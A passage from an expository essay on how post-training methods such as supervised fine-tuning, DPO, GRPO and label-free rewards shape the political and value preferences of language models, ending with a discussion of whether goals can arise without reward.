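Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared the later stages directly in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They trained three base models on answers to survey questions on which two groups of Americans disagree, such as Democrats and Republicans. In each training set, a fixed share of the answers came from one group and the rest from the other. They used either supervised fine-tuning alone or fine-tuning followed by DPO, GRPO or both.

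All the methods passed on the opinions and exaggerated the majority. If 70 percent of the examples came from Democrats, the model sided with Democrats on more than 70 percent of the questions on which it took a side. Counting only each model's most probable answer would exaggerate the majority, since an opinion with a probability of 0.7 would win every time, but this does not fully explain the result. The exaggeration remained when Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities. It was weakest when training ended with GRPO, and it largely disappeared when models reasoned before answering.

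The methods differed more when the model already had a political leaning. Liu and colleagues trained copies of one model to have different leanings, from giving the Republican answer to every question to giving the Democratic answer to 99 percent, and then trained them again on new mixtures. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture could bring any copy back to the middle. After DPO on an even mixture, the copies stayed close to their earlier leanings, and strongly partisan ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach the middle. With GRPO, some copies did not return to the middle under any mixture.

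Reward can only strengthen behaviour that a model already shows at least occasionally, but a label can teach it an answer it almost never gives. Suppose a model gives the Democratic answer with a probability of 0.99. If GRPO samples eight answers, all eight will be the same 92 percent of the time, and the model will then learn nothing from them, even if the reward favours the other answer. A label for the Republican answer produces a loss of −ln 0.01, or 4.61, and corrects the model immediately.

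Opinions could also pass from one model to another without any examples of them. Liu and colleagues trained smaller models on an opinionated model's outputs for tasks that included no explicit opinion questions, and the smaller models still acquired its leanings.

Every training sequence in the study began with supervised fine-tuning, because the base models first had to learn the answer format. The study therefore does not show what reward alone would do to a base model. It also provides little evidence about pretraining. *Value Drifts* (2025), another study of how values change during the later stages of training, deliberately excludes pretraining but accepts that models may acquire values during it.

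### Rewards without labels

Some methods calculate a reward from the model's own answers, without a person or program to check them. TTRL, a 2025 method, has a model answer the same question many times and rewards each answer that matches the most common one. Intuitor, from the same year, rewards the model for confidence, meaning that it concentrates its predictions on a few tokens instead of spreading them evenly.

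Rewarding a model for agreeing with its own most common answer can improve it if it is usually right. If it answers a problem correctly 60 percent of the time, the correct answer will usually be the most common one, and training will make it more frequent. But if the model gives one particular wrong answer 60 percent of the time, the same reward will make that mistake more frequent. Counting the answers isn't enough to distinguish these cases. Rewarding confidence has a similar weakness, since a model can be confident in a wrong answer. In *Absolute Zero*, by contrast, a program ran the model's code, so a wrong answer received no reward even if it was common.

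Questions of preference may have no correct answer. If a model recommends a full cup 60 percent of the time and an empty one 40 percent, rewarding agreement among its answers would teach it to always recommend the full cup. A model with the opposite leaning would learn to always recommend the empty one. The reward turns a leaning from earlier training into a firm preference.

### Goals in the text and goals in the model

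A language model can learn about wants from the statistics of its training text because the text contains a great deal of information about what people want. Rolf and Asada's claim that input statistics contain no information about desire therefore holds for records of objects such as lamps, cups and doors, but not for text about people.

Still, the two robots with opposite goals could use the same library to learn equally well that thirsty people want full cups. A pretrained model seems to side with the thirsty person because its training text expresses people's desires and its developers let it answer with the words it predicts. If they instead used the same model to estimate how likely a sentence is, it would not recommend anything.

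Language models can't show whether a first goal could arise without reward, because they learn from text written by people who already had goals. Testing base models before any later training would at least separate what they learn by predicting text from what labels and rewards add. To learn how goals begin, researchers would need a learner whose data contain no traces of anyone else's goals. Rolf and Asada's reaching robot is closer to this than any chatbot is.
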